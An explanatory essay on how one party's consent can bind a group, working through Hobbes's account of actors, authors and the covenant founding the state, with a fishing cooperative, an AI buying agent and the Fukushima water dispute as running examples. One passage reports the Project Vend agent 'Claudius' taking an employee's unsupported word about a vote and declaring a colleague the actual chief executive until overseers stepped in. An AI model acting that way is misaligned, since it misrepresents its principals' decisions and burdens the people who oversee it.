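# Hobbesian authorization and political theories of representation: when one party's consent counts as a group's

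## What it means for one person to consent for a group

In political representation, one person or body speaks or acts in the name of others. Parliaments, companies, trade unions and clubs all depend on it. One of its central problems is how one person's consent can bind people who never gave their own. Medieval lawyers had worked on that problem for centuries before the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), recast it as a relation between an "actor" who does a deed and an "author" who owns it. Theorists of corporations, constitutions and computer security have since given their own answers.

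### Consent as a change in what others may do

Consent, in the sense that matters here, goes beyond liking a proposal and makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. An owner consents in this sense when she lets a neighbour borrow her camera. Philosophers call this permissive consent, and they still disagree about much of it. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists among the open questions whether consent requires outward behaviour or only a mental attitude, and what determines which actions it permits. But according to *Consent and Normativity*, nearly everyone, inside and outside philosophy, accepts the basic idea that valid consent makes an impermissible act permissible.

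The permission has limits. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets one man into her home has not let in a second man or agreed to a kiss from the first. Within those limits, the person with permission can make many choices without asking again, just as someone who borrows a car need not ask the owner about each turn.

A yes can also be clear in content and have no effect. Suppose two people jointly own something that either may sell. One sells it without telling the other. A third person then asks the other owner for permission to use it, and she says yes. Her answer is sincere and unambiguous, but it permits nothing because she no longer has the power to give that permission. A signature obtained by a death threat also has no effect. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, adds a limit on content, noting that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become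 a slave, however willingly made.

A person who consents for a group looks much more like an official who grants "building consent" for new houses than like an owner who consents to the use of her camera. The owner can consent for a good reason, a bad one or on a whim, but the official has to apply the planning criteria whether or not she likes the house. The official's power also belongs to her role, so it passes to her successor when she leaves. *The Scope of Consent* sets this institutional kind of consent aside to concentrate on individuals.

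### Why a group is harder

A group cannot speak, so a person has to say yes for it, and the listener has to attribute that person's words to everyone else in the group. The members usually disagree, and in most cases nobody has asked most of them.

The *representative* is whoever speaks or acts in the name of another. The *represented* are the people in whose name the representative acts, whether or not they appointed anyone. The *mandate* is what the representative was given power to do, and the limits of that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists what is left out, meaning the opinions and interests that nobody voices, as a component of almost any representation. For example, a representative who reports that "we agree" leaves out the members who objected.

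Suppose a fishing cooperative has 300 members, a board of seven and a chair. An outside buyer is using an AI agent, a program that can negotiate and carry out transactions by itself. The chair tells the agent, "the cooperative agrees." Three requests are on the table:

- (a) to read the landing schedule, which shows when each boat will bring in its fish;
- (b) to take a ten-year lease of the shared ice plant;
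- (c) to reduce individual members' catch shares (the portion of the total catch that each may land) and to change the cooperative's voting rule.

The chair's three words are the same for each request, but their effects would be very different. Reading a schedule does the members little harm, although it reveals the movements of individual boats. The lease commits something they all use, probably for longer than the present chair and board will hold office. Request (c) takes something from each member individually and also alters the procedure by which they could later change their minds.

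### Three claims in one sentence

"The cooperative agrees" could mean that each of the 300 members agrees, that the cooperative has decided by its own procedure, or only that someone with power to bind the cooperative has agreed. Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The first requires evidence of every member's answer, the second requires a record of the decision, and the third requires proof of the person's appointment and its limits.

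A cooperative can make a decision that most of its members did not vote for. Japan's *Fishery Industry Cooperative Act* (1948, English version from Japanese Law Translation) requires two-thirds of the votes cast at a general meeting, with at least half the members attending, for a change to the articles of association or the loss or change of fishery rights. In a cooperative of 300, 100 members, a third of the total, can carry such a motion if 150 attend and vote.

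The board decides ordinary business by a majority of the directors present, and a majority of directors makes a quorum. On a board of seven, four directors can meet and three can win the vote. The law presumes that a director who took part consented to the result unless the minutes record an objection. The board also chooses a representative director, who has authority to take all actions concerning the cooperative's business. When that director deals with an outsider, he or she may be carrying out a decision made by only three people.

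The Japanese rules roughly match common sense about the buyer's requests. Showing someone a schedule looks like ordinary business. Request (c) would almost certainly need the two-thirds vote, since the articles, the fishery rights and the rules for exercising those rights are all on the list. Leases are not reserved for the general meeting, but transfers of certain lines of business are, so whether the lease needs a vote would depend largely on the cooperative's own articles and on how much of its business went with the plant. A cooperative with more than 200 members may replace its general meeting with a meeting of elected representatives (at least 75 of them, for 300 members), but that body cannot decide on the loss or change of fishery rights.

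British law separates the second and third claims in a different way. Suppose a society's rules require a members' vote for any long lease, and the committee signs one without a vote. The *Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014* protects an outsider who deals in good faith by treating the committee's power to bind the society as free of any limit in the rules. The outsider has no duty to enquire, and knowing that the committee is exceeding its powers does not by itself count as bad faith. The *Companies Act 2006* gives similar protection to people who deal with a company's directors.

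So the law can hold a society to a lease that the society never agreed to under its own rules. But the protection covers the committee and those it authorizes, so it would not automatically help a buyer who had heard only from a chair acting alone. Nor does such a rule turn an unauthorized signature into the members' consent, because it only decides whether the outsider or the society bears the loss when something goes wrong inside the society.

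### From many answers to one

Members' individual answers may not be a safer basis for a group's consent than the decision of a chair or board. *Collective consent in networks* (2021), a conference abstract about personal data on social media, distinguishes "distributed consent", which rests on structured, connected choices by individuals, from "group consent", which the group gives as an agent and which therefore requires a group unified and robust enough to have the power to consent. On its account, individual choices alone are inadequate for social media because one user's data can expose everyone in that user's network. On a smaller scale, a member who hands over the landing schedule also reveals the other members' plans.

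Counting how many members consent also leaves open what result amounts to the group's consent. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) observe that people have historically understood consent as an individual act, and that some work equates a group's consent with that of a representative. They start instead from the members' attitudes and give three reasons for withholding collective consent from an option: too few people consent to it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

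Dong and colleagues' treatment of minorities bears most on request (c). Suppose the cooperative has ten possible ways of dividing a smaller catch, and 240 members with large boats approve the one that most hurts the other 60, who have small boats. Four-fifths in favour would satisfy most thresholds. But under what the paper calls the disapproval veto core, a coalition's blocking power grows with its size. A fifth of the voters can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer more than four-fifths of the options to it. With ten options, all 60 must therefore rank the division last, and if they also all disapprove of it, it fails even though 240 members approve.

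Whether a cooperative should adopt such a rule is a separate question. But "most members said yes" and "the group consents" are different statements, and inferring the second from the first requires some principle.

### A dispute over "understanding"

Japan's fishing cooperatives were at the centre of a real dispute of this kind in 2023. Newsday reported that the government had promised in 2015 not to begin releasing treated radioactive water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant without "understanding" from fishing groups. The National Federation of Fisheries Cooperative Associations had a collective position against the release. In June 2023 its general meeting adopted a special resolution opposing it for the fourth year running, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Fisheries Association Passes Resolution Opposing Fukushima Nuclear Plant Contaminated Water Discharge*.

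On 21 August the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and the industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, met the federation's head, Masanobu Sakamoto. Before the talks Sakamoto said the group's opposition had "not changed one bit". Afterwards Nishimura said the government had won "a degree of understanding", enough to let it decide on the release the next day. Reuters' *Fishing industry has some 'understanding' on Fukushima water release* reports both remarks.

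Kishida's own account was more careful. In the Cabinet Public Relations Office's *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida* (2023), he reported that Sakamoto now better understood the safety of the discharge and the government's approach to protecting livelihoods. He also relayed the Fukushima prefectural federation's view that the promise was not yet fulfilled but had not been broken. The release began that Thursday. In a joint statement that Nordot carried, the national federation repeated that its opposition had not changed.

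The federation's general meeting had refused. Its head then acknowledged the safety case, but that did not amount to permission, and he had no evident mandate to reverse the meeting's decision in a conversation with ministers. The word "understanding" made it easy to treat his acknowledgment as consent, because it can mean either following an argument or accepting its conclusion. A promise to obtain the federation's *consent*, specifying which body had to give it, would have been much harder to reinterpret.

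### When the listener is an AI agent

In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic describes an AI agent that took one person's word for how a group had voted. The agent, "Claudius", was a modified version of Anthropic's Claude model and ran an office shop. While staff were voting on a name for the shop's chief executive, another AI agent, one employee convinced Claudius, without offering any evidence, that an entire part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague called Mihir. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

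Those models are now old, and the staff were playing, but Claudius still made two separate errors. It accepted one person's report as the votes of many, and then it treated a vote about a name as a vote about an office. The second would have been an error even if all the votes had been real.

Consent is more complicated when one agent serves several people at once. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) includes a call for group consent and negotiation protocols for such agents, and raises the question of whose consent should govern effects on bystanders. The buyer's agent is in a simpler position because it works for only one side. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's guidance for its models, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. An agent following that guidance need not argue the fishermen's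 case, but being considerate towards 300 people plausibly includes some care about whether they, or anyone entitled to answer for them, agreed.

### The questions to ask

The agent could take the chair's sentence apart in this order:

1. Whose act is it? The chair spoke, and something has to make those words the cooperative's rather than the chair's own.
2. Is there one party here at all, or only 300 people with a shared name and a shared ice plant?
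3. If there is one party, how does it decide when its members disagree?
4. What did it hand over? A mandate to share a schedule may not stretch to a ten-year lease.
5. How freely may the chair decide? The members may expect the chair to follow their instructions, or to use personal judgment.
6. What can no officeholder give away? The rule that gives members their votes is a likely candidate.
7. What does appointment leave out? A properly elected chair may resemble few of the members or serve them badly, which is one reason the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four kinds of representation.
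8. How can the agent check the claim, when all it has so far is the chair's word?

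## How an act done by one person becomes the act of another: Hobbes's rules

The chair of the fishing cooperative has said yes to the buyer's agent, who needs to know whose consent that was. Hobbes takes up that kind of question in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. The first half of the chapter is mostly definitions and rules about agreements, including one for representatives who pretend to have authority.

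### Persons, actors and authors

Hobbes defines a person as anyone whose words or actions other people consider either as his own or as representing those of someone or something else. He is a natural person when they are considered his own, and a "feigned" or artificial person when they are considered to represent another's. The chair is a natural person when ordering lunch and an artificial person when announcing the cooperative's decision, and may switch between the two in one conversation.

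Hobbes takes the word "person" from the theatre. The Latin *persona* meant an actor's disguise, sometimes specifically the mask, and people later applied it to anyone who speaks or acts for another, in court as well as on stage. So an "actor" in Hobbes is any representative, such as an attorney, deputy or vicar. He quotes Cicero's remark that he bore three persons at once: his own, his adversary's and the judge's.

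Hobbes did not use "artificial person" consistently. Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, points out that the grammar of Hobbes's definition leaves unclear whether the artificial person is the representative or the represented. In 1651 Hobbes went on to treat the representative as the artificial person, but in *De Homine* (1658) he used the term for the represented.

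Hobbes uses the idea of authority to explain who answers for what a representative says and does. Just as the owner of goods has dominion, the right to possess them, the owner of an action is its *author* and has *authority*, the right to do it. A representative acts by authority when he has a commission or licence from the person whose right it is. When a fishmonger sends an assistant to sell a barrel of herring, the assistant sells it by the fishmonger's right, so the sale is the fishmonger's. Skinner traces the model to the Roman law of ships and shops, under which owners could be liable for what their captains and managers did on their behalf.

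An obvious objection is that the fishmonger did not do anything. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made this objection to Hobbes's own example of a master who orders a servant to give money to a stranger. The master loses the same money as if he had handed it over himself, but he did not act. Skinner replies that Hobbes needs only a weaker claim, that the master must answer for the payment as if he had made it. That claim is enough for the cooperative too, because the agent wants to know who will have to stand by the yes, regardless of who said it.

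This vocabulary was new in Hobbes's work. *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007) describes chapter 16 as having no counterpart in *The Elements of Law* (circulated in 1640) or *De Cive* (1642). Both books discuss groups as "civil persons", but neither mentions authors who authorize. The words were already in political use, though. In 1642 a parliamentary pamphleteer had written of "Authors" who must take responsibility for their "Actions".

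Scholars disagree about how much the new terms added. Orwin observes in *On the Sovereign Authorization* (1975) that it "has not proved easy" to show how they improved on the earlier versions. Odzuck reports in *The puzzle of the sovereign's smile* (2024) that some interpreters see them only as a political or rhetorical move. Skinner thinks they filled a gap, because the earlier books had no way to tell a genuine attribution from a counterfeit one. Being able to tell them apart is a large improvement for an agent, whatever Hobbes's motives were.

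### The rules for agreements

Hobbes's rules concern covenants, meaning agreements in which at least one side has yet to perform. The ten-year lease of the ice plant is a covenant.

A representative who makes a covenant by authority binds the author as fully as if the author had made it in person. If the members commissioned the chair to lease the plant, they cannot escape by saying that they never met the buyer or would have held out for a higher rent. (Whether 300 people can count as one party is a separate problem, which Hobbes takes up later in the chapter.)

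The author is not bound by agreements that go beyond the commission. If the members told the chair to share landing schedules with buyers, that instruction does not authorize the chair to lease a buyer the plant. If they authorized a one-season lease, a ten-year lease does not bind them, although Hobbes does not say whether the buyer would then get one season or nothing.

The commission can be unwritten. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes allows people to transfer rights by inference as well as in express words, and he counts silence and inaction among the possible signs. A chair who has leased the plant to three buyers in a row while the members looked on may therefore have an unwritten commission.

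Under Hobbes's rule, anyone who makes a covenant with a representative without knowing his authority does so "at his own peril". If the agent relies on the chair's word and the members gave no authority, the buyer has no lease from them and no complaint against them. The British statute on co-operatives can put the loss on the society instead. Hobbes's rule protects the members from losing their ice plant through a stranger's carelessness, but it requires every buyer to investigate every seller.

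The outsider does have a remedy if he has only the representative's word. He can demand to see the authority, and if the representative does not show it, he is no longer obliged, because Hobbes holds that a covenant with the author is not valid without the author's "counter-assurance". So if the agent asks for the minutes and the chair refuses to produce them, the buyer can withdraw even after signing. If the agent never asks and the chair does have the authority, the lease remains binding.

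Hobbes makes an exception when the outsider knew from the start that he would have only the representative's word. That covenant is valid, but the representative has made himself its author. A chair who says "there are no minutes, you'll have to trust me" makes a personal agreement with any buyer who accepts those terms. Likewise, a covenant made on feigned authority binds only the person who feigned it.

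An agreement with the chair personally may not be worth much, because the chair does not own the plant. According to chapter 14, a promise to do something known to be impossible is not a covenant, but a promise that seemed possible and later proves impossible still binds its maker to pay the value. A chair who honestly overestimated the commission would then owe the buyer the value of the lease. Oddly, the position of a chair who lied is less clear, because the liar knew the promise was impossible to keep.

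The rules work less well for the other two requests. On request (c), a chair acting without authority could give up at most the chair's own catch share. On request (a), once the agent has read the landing schedule, the buyer knows where the boats will be, and holding the chair responsible does not change that. Hobbes's rules determine who owes what afterwards, but they cannot prevent a harm that is complete as soon as someone acts on the chair's consent.

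### When the limits are in writing

Hobbes returns to representatives with limited powers in chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, which covers bodies that exist under a sovereign, such as colonial governments and trading companies. Their representatives' powers vary so much that nobody could remember the limits, so Hobbes requires the sovereign to set them out in letters. The general law applies where the letters set no limit. Whatever a single representative does beyond the letters and the law is his own act. The nearest modern equivalent to those letters is probably the cooperative's articles of association, which the agent could ask to see.

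Under the chapter's rules on debt, a single representative who borrows from a stranger owes the debt himself. He pays it from the common stock if there is one and otherwise from his own estate, and the members owe nothing personally. When an assembly borrows, everyone who voted for the loan owes the whole of it until somebody pays, and those who voted against or stayed away owe nothing. If three directors on a board of seven outvote one while three are absent, only the three who voted for the loan would owe the money. Hobbes therefore advises dissenters to have their objection recorded. Directors of a Japanese fishing cooperative have a similar reason to do so, since the law presumes they consented unless their objection is on record.

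Hobbes applies a harsher rule to trading companies. He thinks all their members should be free to attend the assembly, and he makes every member liable for the whole of a debt to a stranger, because a stranger "can take no notice of their private laws". Yet in the case of the single borrower, he used the stranger's ignorance of the letters as a reason to excuse the members from liability. Since he draws opposite conclusions from the same ignorance, the definition of an author alone does not seem to settle who should bear the risk of an unclear mandate. A fishing cooperative trades for its members but acts through a board and a chair, so it could plausibly fall under either rule.

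### Representation without an author

Hobbes's definition of a person allows words and actions to be attributed "truly or by fiction", and he thinks nearly anything can be represented by fiction. A rector can represent a church, a master a hospital and an overseer a bridge. A bridge cannot authorize anyone, so the overseer's authority has to come from the bridge's owners or governors. Hobbes describes it as authority to procure the bridge's maintenance. The manager of the ice plant is in much the same position and could order a new compressor on the plant's behalf, but could not lease the plant out if authorized only to keep it running.

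Hobbes says guardians can represent people who lack the use of reason, such as children. The guardian's authority comes from whoever has the right to govern them. A child becomes the author of what the guardian did only if she later gains the use of reason and judges the act reasonable. If a ten-year-old had inherited a boat and its catch share, a guardian could answer request (c) for her, and she could judge the answer as an adult. Hobbes does not say what would then happen to an outsider who had relied on the answer.

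Hobbes's strangest example is the idol. Although an idol, as he says, "is nothing", pagan gods held property and rights through officers whom the state appointed and whose authority came entirely from the state.

In all of these cases, the authority comes from a third party who controls the represented person or thing, and Hobbes holds that such control requires a state. According to chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, without a state everyone has a right to everything, so nobody owns a bridge in a way that would let him appoint its overseer. Hobbes says that guardians for children can't be appointed without a state either, because there is no "dominion of persons" before civil government. This is hard to reconcile with a later chapter in which, as Skinner notes, a mother has dominion over her infant in the state of nature. By Hobbes's own reasoning, she should be able to appoint a guardian without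 a state.

Commentators also disagree about what "by fiction" covers. Skinner reserves it for stage characters such as Agamemnon, and argues that an authorized overseer's acts "truly" count as the bridge's. Fleming, in *Reply to Critics*, follows the political theorist David Runciman in holding that the state is represented by fiction, "like a bridge or an idol". The English text supports Fleming on the bridge, since Hobbes lists it directly after his remark about fiction. Skinner can point to the Latin version of 1668, where Hobbes wrote instead that few things are incapable of being persons. On either reading, someone who controls the bridge must have appointed the overseer. If the cooperative is distinct from its 300 members, it may likewise need someone else to authorize its representative.

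### Wrongful orders and guarantees

Members can tell a chair to do something wrong. For example, the cooperative might promise one skipper to keep her boat's movements private, and the members might then order the chair to send the buyer the full schedule. Sending it would break a covenant, which is against the law of nature, Hobbes's name for the rules that reason prescribes for peace and self-preservation. If the chair had already covenanted to obey, Hobbes holds that the members break that law and the chair does not, and that the chair would breach a covenant by refusing.

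He is harder on the representative when the act is a crime. In a passage from chapter 27 reprinted in Pomona College's *Authorization* (2013), he says that a person who breaks the law on another's authority has an excuse against the author, because no one should accuse his own instrument of what is really his own act. The person has no such excuse against an injured third party, to whom both are criminals. If sending the schedule was illegal, the skipper could blame both the members and the chair.

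Michael Green argues in the Pomona College seminar notes *Hobbes on authorization* (2014) that this does not fit Hobbes's own definition. If authority is a right received from the person who has it, nobody could authorize a crime, because nobody has a right to commit one. Green traces the problem to the comparison between owning actions and owning goods. Owning a barrel of herring means having rights over it, but owning an action means being responsible for it, and people can be responsible for things they had no right to do. He therefore distinguishes between authorization as extending one's rights to a representative and authorization as taking ownership of what the representative does.

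Green's distinction seems right, and it matters most for request (c). A resolution that "we stand behind whatever the chair does" makes the members who vote for it responsible for the result, but it does not give the chair a right to cut another member's catch share unless those voters had that right to give.

Hobbes also recognizes authors who own another's act only conditionally. These are sureties, who undertake to do something if the other person has not done it by a certain time. A bank that promises to refund the buyer's deposit if the cooperative has not handed over the ice plant by June is a surety. Such a guarantee can help an agent that cannot confirm the chair's authority, because someone solvent will pay if the members turn out not to be bound, though it does not make the lease the members' act.

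### Why the grant binds, and whether the members can take it back

Hobbes relies on chapter 14 to explain why giving authority should bind anyone, since the rules in chapter 16 only identify who is bound. In chapter 14, a person who has granted away a right has a duty not to hinder the recipient from using it, and going back on the grant is an injustice. Hobbes compares this injustice to absurdity in an argument, because the unjust person voluntarily undoes what he voluntarily did, just as the absurd speaker contradicts what he said at the start.

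The comparison by itself gives Hobbes little support. People often change their minds without wronging anyone, and a member who supported the lease in March and opposes it in April need not be absurd. His argument depends on the idea that the right now belongs to someone else, as a sold horse belongs to its buyer. Hobbes adds that words are weak bonds, which hold only because people fear the consequences of breaking them. Where no common power can enforce a covenant and neither side has yet performed, any reasonable suspicion makes it void.

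Hobbes asks whether a grant was voluntary, and he counts acts done from fear as voluntary, so he accepts grants that most people would reject. Someone who promises money to a thief under threat must pay unless the civil law releases him. By the same reasoning, a commission that the chair got by threatening the members would be valid until a court set it aside.

Hobbes does not say in chapter 16 whether an author can take the authority back. The answer depends on whether authorizing someone means giving up the right in question. Skinner thinks it does, and that the author therefore has a duty not to interfere with the representative's discretion in using the right. Under chapter 14, a covenant ends only when the person bound performs it or the other side forgives it. If Skinner is right, this rule would mean that the members could not take back the chair's authority without the chair's agreement.

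That would be a strange result for a cooperative, and Hobbes's text does not clearly require it. He speaks of a "commission, or license", and someone who gives a licence normally keeps the underlying right. A homeowner who asks an estate agent to find a buyer can usually still dismiss the agent. The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Skinner is answering on this point, held that authorization is not a transfer of right in Hobbes's usual sense. Hobbes's formula for creating a state gives Gauthier some support, because each person says "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself". If authorizing already meant giving up the right, the second verb would be unnecessary, although seventeenth-century writers often repeated themselves.

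Hobbes clearly thinks that subjects cannot withdraw their authority from a sovereign. In the passages Odzuck quotes from chapter 18, a monarch's subjects may not cast off monarchy without his permission, because they are bound by promises to each other, "every man to every man", to accept whatever he does as their own act. The members of a fishing cooperative have presumably made no such promises to keep a particular chair.

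They can also avoid the problem by limiting the authority they give. Hobbes lets an author set any limits on a commission, and he mentions bodies that last only for a time fixed in writing. If members authorize a chair "until we elect another," the chair's authority ends when they do, even if Skinner is right about the transfer.

If the chair signed a lease with authority before being replaced, the lease would still bind the members. Under Hobbes's first rule they made it themselves, and only the other party can release them. Anything the old chair signs afterwards is the old chair's own act. Hobbes has no rule that the members must tell the other party about the change, so if that party's agent relied on last month's minutes, the party would bear the risk.

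## How many people become one party: Hobbes on the multitude and the state

Hobbes's rules for agreements are easiest to apply when the author is one person, like the fishmonger with the barrel of herring. The cooperative has 300 members, so we need to explain how they can be one party to the lease before we can ask whether the cooperative authorized it. Hobbes addresses this in the second half of *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, then uses his answer to explain how a state is formed.

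### One representative makes one party

Hobbes holds that a multitude becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents it with the individual consent of every member. What makes the person one is "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". Three hundred people with different opinions can therefore be one party if each of them has authorized the same representative. Without a common representative, they would be 300 parties even if they agreed about everything.

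Hobbes was arguing against the view that a people was already a corporate body and could make a contract with its king. Skinner traces this view to writers of the French religious wars. In 1642 the English pamphleteer Henry Parker used it on Parliament's behalf. He argued that a king is greater than any one subject but less than all of them together, so the people as a whole could take back the power they had given him.

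Hobbes replies in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, with a dilemma about "all together". If it means each subject individually, Parker's side has already granted that the king is greater. If it means the people as one person, that person exists only through the king who represents it, so its power is the king's power.

The same reasoning would apply if 200 angry members gathered outside the office and announced that "the cooperative" had dismissed its chair. If the chair is the only representative, Hobbes would see them as 200 individuals, because they are one party only through the chair. But most cooperatives also have a general meeting that can act for the members under its own rules. Hobbes's conclusion depends on there being only one representative, a condition he insists on for states but a cooperative need not accept.

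Hobbes's account also explains how a group can outlast its members. On Fleming's reading, a multitude remains one person as long as it has an unbroken series of authorized representatives. He argues that the Polish Republic survived the annexation of its whole territory because people with authority continued to speak and act in its name. A break in the series is a problem for this account. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes says that if a monarch gives up sovereignty for himself and his heirs, the subjects return to "the absolute liberty of nature". Taken literally, this would mean that a cooperative whose only representative resigned would stop existing until the next election, which would cause problems for anyone holding a lease from it.

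### How much each member hands over

Because a multitude is naturally many, Hobbes treats its members as many authors. Each gives the common representative authority "from himself in particular". Each member owns everything the representative does if they give this authority "without stint" (without limit), but only what they authorized if they set limits.

An unlimited grant of authority would settle all three of the buyer's requests. The chair could release the schedule, lease the ice plant, cut the catch shares and change the voting rule, and every member would be the author of all of it. With a limited grant, the agent has to check each request against the terms of the grant.

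Hobbes does not consider what happens when members set different limits. Suppose 200 members authorize the chair to lease the ice plant for ten years and 100 authorize only one season. By his rule, a ten-year lease binds the first 200 members but not the other 100, even though there is only one plant to lease. Articles of association avoid the problem by giving every member's grant the same terms. Without a common document, it is probably safest to assume that the chair can commit the plant only as far as the most cautious member allowed.

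### When the representative is a board

Hobbes allows the representative to be an assembly, which seems to bring back the problem of how many people become one party, because an assembly is also a multitude. Skinner points out that Hobbes never explains how an assembly can represent a state, and mentions the philosopher David Copp's suggestion that assemblies must be their own representatives. Hobbes does explain how to find an assembly's voice, by subtracting the minority's votes from the majority's.

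Suppose the board votes four to three for the ten-year lease. For Hobbes, each no cancels one yes, which leaves one yes uncontradicted. He concludes that this remaining vote is the only voice the assembly has. The board has therefore said yes, and so have the members who authorized it.

The subtraction leaves one vote unopposed, but it does not obviously follow that this vote represents all seven directors. The three who lost still think the lease is a mistake. Pairing votes off one for one also assumes that all votes weigh the same, which a defender of majority rule ought to argue for. And if an uncontradicted vote were enough, a lone director who turned up while the other six were ill could lease out the plant, which quorum rules exist partly to prevent.

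Subtraction also fails when there are more than two options. If three directors want a ten-year lease, two want a one-year lease and two want none, the ten-year lease has the most support, but four directors oppose it. Five oppose each of the other options, so the board has no voice. The chair can restore one by splitting the matter into yes-or-no questions, but the majority's answers can be inconsistent with each other.

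Real institutions do not always treat a majority's surplus of votes as decisive. Under the Japanese statute on fishery cooperatives, a motion to give up fishery rights needs two-thirds of the vote, so it fails at 60 to 40 even though 20 votes in favor are not canceled by votes against.

Hobbes's argument in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, seems more defensible. In it, people confer their power on one man, or on an assembly that can reduce their wills "by plurality of voices, unto one will". If the members agreed to be represented by a body that decides by majority, the four-to-three vote binds them because of that agreement. Subtracting one side's votes from the other's is then only a way to read the result. This argument also leaves members free to choose a different threshold.

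Ties usually leave an assembly "mute". If one director is absent and the others divide three to three, the board has decided nothing. Hobbes makes an exception where one outcome is the absence of the other. A court that divides equally on whether to condemn a prisoner has acquitted him, because failing to condemn him amounts to acquitting him, while failing to acquit him does not amount to condemning him. Likewise, if the board ties on granting the lease, there is no lease, and if it ties on ending an existing lease, the lease stays in force.

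Hobbes says that three or more men or assemblies are "no representative" if each can veto all the others, because they will often fail to reach a decision when the stakes are highest, especially in war. In chapter 18 he also blames the English civil war on the opinion that sovereign powers were divided between the King, the Lords and the Commons.

But Hobbes still calls an even-numbered assembly a representative, even though he says it is often mute, so silence alone cannot be what disqualifies the others. Silence can also be useful, because while a country under attack may need a quick answer, members whose catch shares are at stake under request (c) might well prefer a representative that finds it hard to say yes.

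### The covenant that founds a state

Hobbes thinks that a large group needs a common power, as well as an agreement, to hold it together. People who unite to win a battle fall out once the common enemy has gone. In chapter 17 he considers bees and ants, which live together without a government, and lists ways in which people differ from them. Among other things, people compete for honour, many of them think they could run things better than whoever is in charge, and they can use the "art of words" to make good look like evil.

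People create that power by covenanting with each other. It is as if each person told every other that he authorizes a particular man or assembly and gives up his right of governing himself, "on this condition, that thou give up thy right to him". Hobbes calls the result "a real unity". It is more than agreement because the many become a single person, the commonwealth or state. Whoever represents that person is the sovereign.

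The sovereign makes no promise in this covenant. If the 300 members founded a state this way, they would make 44,850 agreements, one between each pair of members, and none with the sovereign.

Under the covenant, each person becomes the author of what the sovereign does "in those things which concern the common peace and safety". This wording seems to set one limit, but no subject can appeal to it against the sovereign, because in the next chapter Hobbes makes him the judge of what peace and safety require.

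### Those who voted for someone else

The founders still have to choose a sovereign, and Hobbes has them vote. In chapter 18 everyone agrees to authorize whomever the majority chooses, and those who voted against the winner authorize his actions as fully as those who voted for him.

This is puzzling because Hobbes requires each member's individual consent. Suppose 180 members of the cooperative voted for the present chair and 120 voted for a rival. The 120 tried to stop this person from representing them, so it is odd to call them authors of what the chair does.

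Hobbes's answer depends on an agreement made before the vote. He says that anyone who voluntarily joined the assembly tacitly covenanted to accept the majority's choice, so this covenant authorizes whomever the vote selects. Similarly, two friends who toss a coin to decide who pays for dinner have both agreed to pay if they lose, though neither wants to.

Everything therefore depends on the earlier covenant. The subtraction argument cannot replace it, because that argument identifies the voice of a body that already represents people, and the founders do not yet have such a body. Attendance is not always a sign of agreement either. A man might go to the assembly to argue against having any sovereign, or announce at the door that he will accept only his own candidate.

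Hobbes argues that people who refuse the majority's choice or never joined the assembly must either submit or remain in the condition of war, in which anyone may destroy them without injustice. This danger gives them a strong motive to consent, but it does not show that they have consented.

The outvoted members of a cooperative are in a better position because they joined under articles that provided for elections, and they can usually resign. So it is reasonable to say that the 120 authorized the chair by joining, at least for the powers a chair had then. It is less clear that joining authorized later changes to the terms, such as the new voting rule in request (c).

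### Why the sovereign cannot break the agreement

Hobbes argues that a sovereign cannot breach a covenant with his subjects because he never made one. The sovereign could not have made it with the people as a whole, since they were not one person until he represented them. If he had made a separate covenant with each of them, it would have become void once he was sovereign, because anything a subject later called a breach would be that subject's own act. If the two sides disagreed about whether he had breached it, no judge could decide between them, and they would be back at war.

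Hobbes adds that nobody can injure himself, so a subject who complains of an injury from the sovereign is complaining about something he himself is the author of. Hobbes allows that sovereigns can commit "iniquity", or violate the law of nature, but says this is no injustice to the subject. His example in chapter 21 is King David, who had the innocent Uriah killed. Hobbes says that David wronged God but did no injury to Uriah, because Uriah himself had given David the right to do as he pleased.

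The argument about separate covenants works only if the subjects' authorization was unlimited. If they had authorized the sovereign only to act within his promises, a breach would be his own act under Hobbes's rule for limited commissions. So a breach is impossible because the subjects authorized the sovereign "without stint", not simply because he represents them.

The lack of a judge remains a serious practical worry, but it shows only that no one could settle the complaint. If two boats collide in fog with no witnesses, one skipper may still have been at fault.

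Hobbes's defenders can say that his sovereign does have duties. Skinner stresses that the sovereign holds an office whose fundamental duty is to secure the people's safety and contentment. Hobbes even lets a subject sue the sovereign over a debt or a piece of land when the sovereign claims it under an existing law. But the sovereign can escape the lawsuit by basing his claim on his power instead, and the subjects have no right to hold him to the duties of his office. Pitkin's later criticism of Hobbes starts from a similar gap between having duties and being answerable for them.

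In *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, Fleming keeps Hobbes's account of representation but rejects part of his account of authority. He thinks political authorization need not be unanimous, unlimited or irrevocable. A cooperative can certainly authorize its chair in this way, since courts can judge whether the chair has kept to the terms.

### Fear, and consent that nobody remembers giving

In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes turns from states founded by an assembly to states founded by conquest, in which the defeated submit to the victor to save their lives. He thinks their consent is as valid as that of the assembly's members, who also consented out of fear, though their fear was of each other. If fear made covenants void, he argues, nobody in any state would have a duty to obey.

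Hobbes requires an actual covenant, because victory alone gives the victor no right over the defeated. A captive in chains has promised nothing and may justly escape or even kill his captor. His duty to obey begins when he promises obedience and the victor trusts him with his bodily liberty.

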